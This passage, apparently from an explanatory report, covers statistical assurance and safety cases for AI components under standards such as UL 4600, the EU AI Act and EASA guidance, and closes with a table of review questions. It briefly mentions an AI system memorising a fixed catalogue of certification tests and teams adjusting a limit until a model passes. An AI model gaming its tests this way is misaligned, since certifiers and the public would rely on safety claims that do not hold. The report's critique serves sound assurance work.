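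The main objection is that a good enough world model or specification may not be available. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. Zheng and colleagues consider complete verification of general-purpose models "technically remote". They also warn that if a perception model omits a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct but wrong about the actual scene. They would instead let a learned controller operate within limits and give control to a simple verified controller when its assumptions fail.

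The proposal is most convincing for narrow functions such as stopping short of a pedestrian, which has a clear definition and well-understood physics. For an agent that reads email and makes payments, engineers can specify that money goes only to approved accounts, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm in general.

### Engineers who distrust a single number

Some safety engineers doubt that confidence in an argument can be expressed as a number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes interviews with 19 practitioners, in which respondents doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to single values or trust the results. Herd and colleagues say practical use of methods for quantifying confidence is weak, mainly because they take extra effort and lack guidance. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't merge proofs, test statistics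 and field observations into one score, because they are different kinds of evidence.

These are good reasons not to print "87% confidence" on the front of a safety case. The 5% doubt about the recordings was invented, and an assessor could as easily have chosen 2% or 10%. But even a 1% doubt would raise the worst-case probability to 1.1%, 11 times the certified rate, and readers could easily miss this in an argument without numbers. Engineers can report the certified rate with its statistical confidence, list the other assumptions beside it, and use rough probabilities only to find which doubt matters most.

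### What standards ask of statistical evidence

Current standards require a safety argument but leave much of the statistics to the engineers. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that three documents call for an assurance argument, another name for a safety case: UL 4600 for autonomous products, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 for AI in safety functions generally. It also finds that existing standards lack detailed methods for producing sound evidence about AI components. According to Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, an argument is valid under UL 4600 only if every claim is supported by evidence that rests on objective data. UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators to check claims during operation. Locherer and colleagues give the example of an indicator that raises an alarm after five successive missed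 detections of a person.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. A limit of 1 violation in 2,000 encounters, chosen before the test, fits that wording well. However, neither the AI Act nor the EU's Machinery Regulation mentions assurance arguments, according to Locherer and colleagues. They warn that an AI system could memorise a fixed catalogue of certification tests, and suggest that the certification authority create representative data unknown to the developer. This would also prevent developers from tuning a model on the cases later used to certify it.

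Aviation guidance is still developing. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which now covers advanced automation with no human present. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) listed the evidence that authorities should ask about, including representative data, performance on new cases, robustness, monitoring for drift, and tests in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper sets no failure rate, sample size or confidence level. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

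A calibrated bound can supply only part of that evidence. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an EASA requirement to show complete coverage of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component may operate. A random sample can miss part of that domain. If a condition occurs in 1 in 10,000 encounters, there is a 48% chance that none of the vehicle's 7,376 recordings includes it. The bound on the average failure rate is still valid, but the engineers need separate tests to show coverage of that condition.

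### Review questions

A reviewer who isn't a statistician can find many serious faults by asking these questions. Any of the answers on the right should stop approval until the engineers have corrected the argument.

| Question | Answer that should fail |
|---|---|
| What event does the bound limit, and how often may it happen? | "The model is 99.9% accurate per frame." |
| Does the stated confidence apply to the installed version? | "The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets." |
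| How did the team choose its calibration cases? | "We pooled all the frames and split them at random." |
| How did the team use those cases before the final count? | "We adjusted the limit until the model passed." |
| Who or what supplied the labels, and how often are they wrong? | "Another model labelled them, and its scores are good." |
| How do the component bounds combine? | "The suppliers are different, so we multiplied the failure rates." |
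| Why should the recordings match operation? | "The shift detector hasn't raised an alarm." |
| Which attacks does the claim cover? | "The model is robust." |
| What happens after an update? | "The new model scores higher, so the old bound still applies." |
| What if an assumption is false? | "The 95% confidence already allows for that." |
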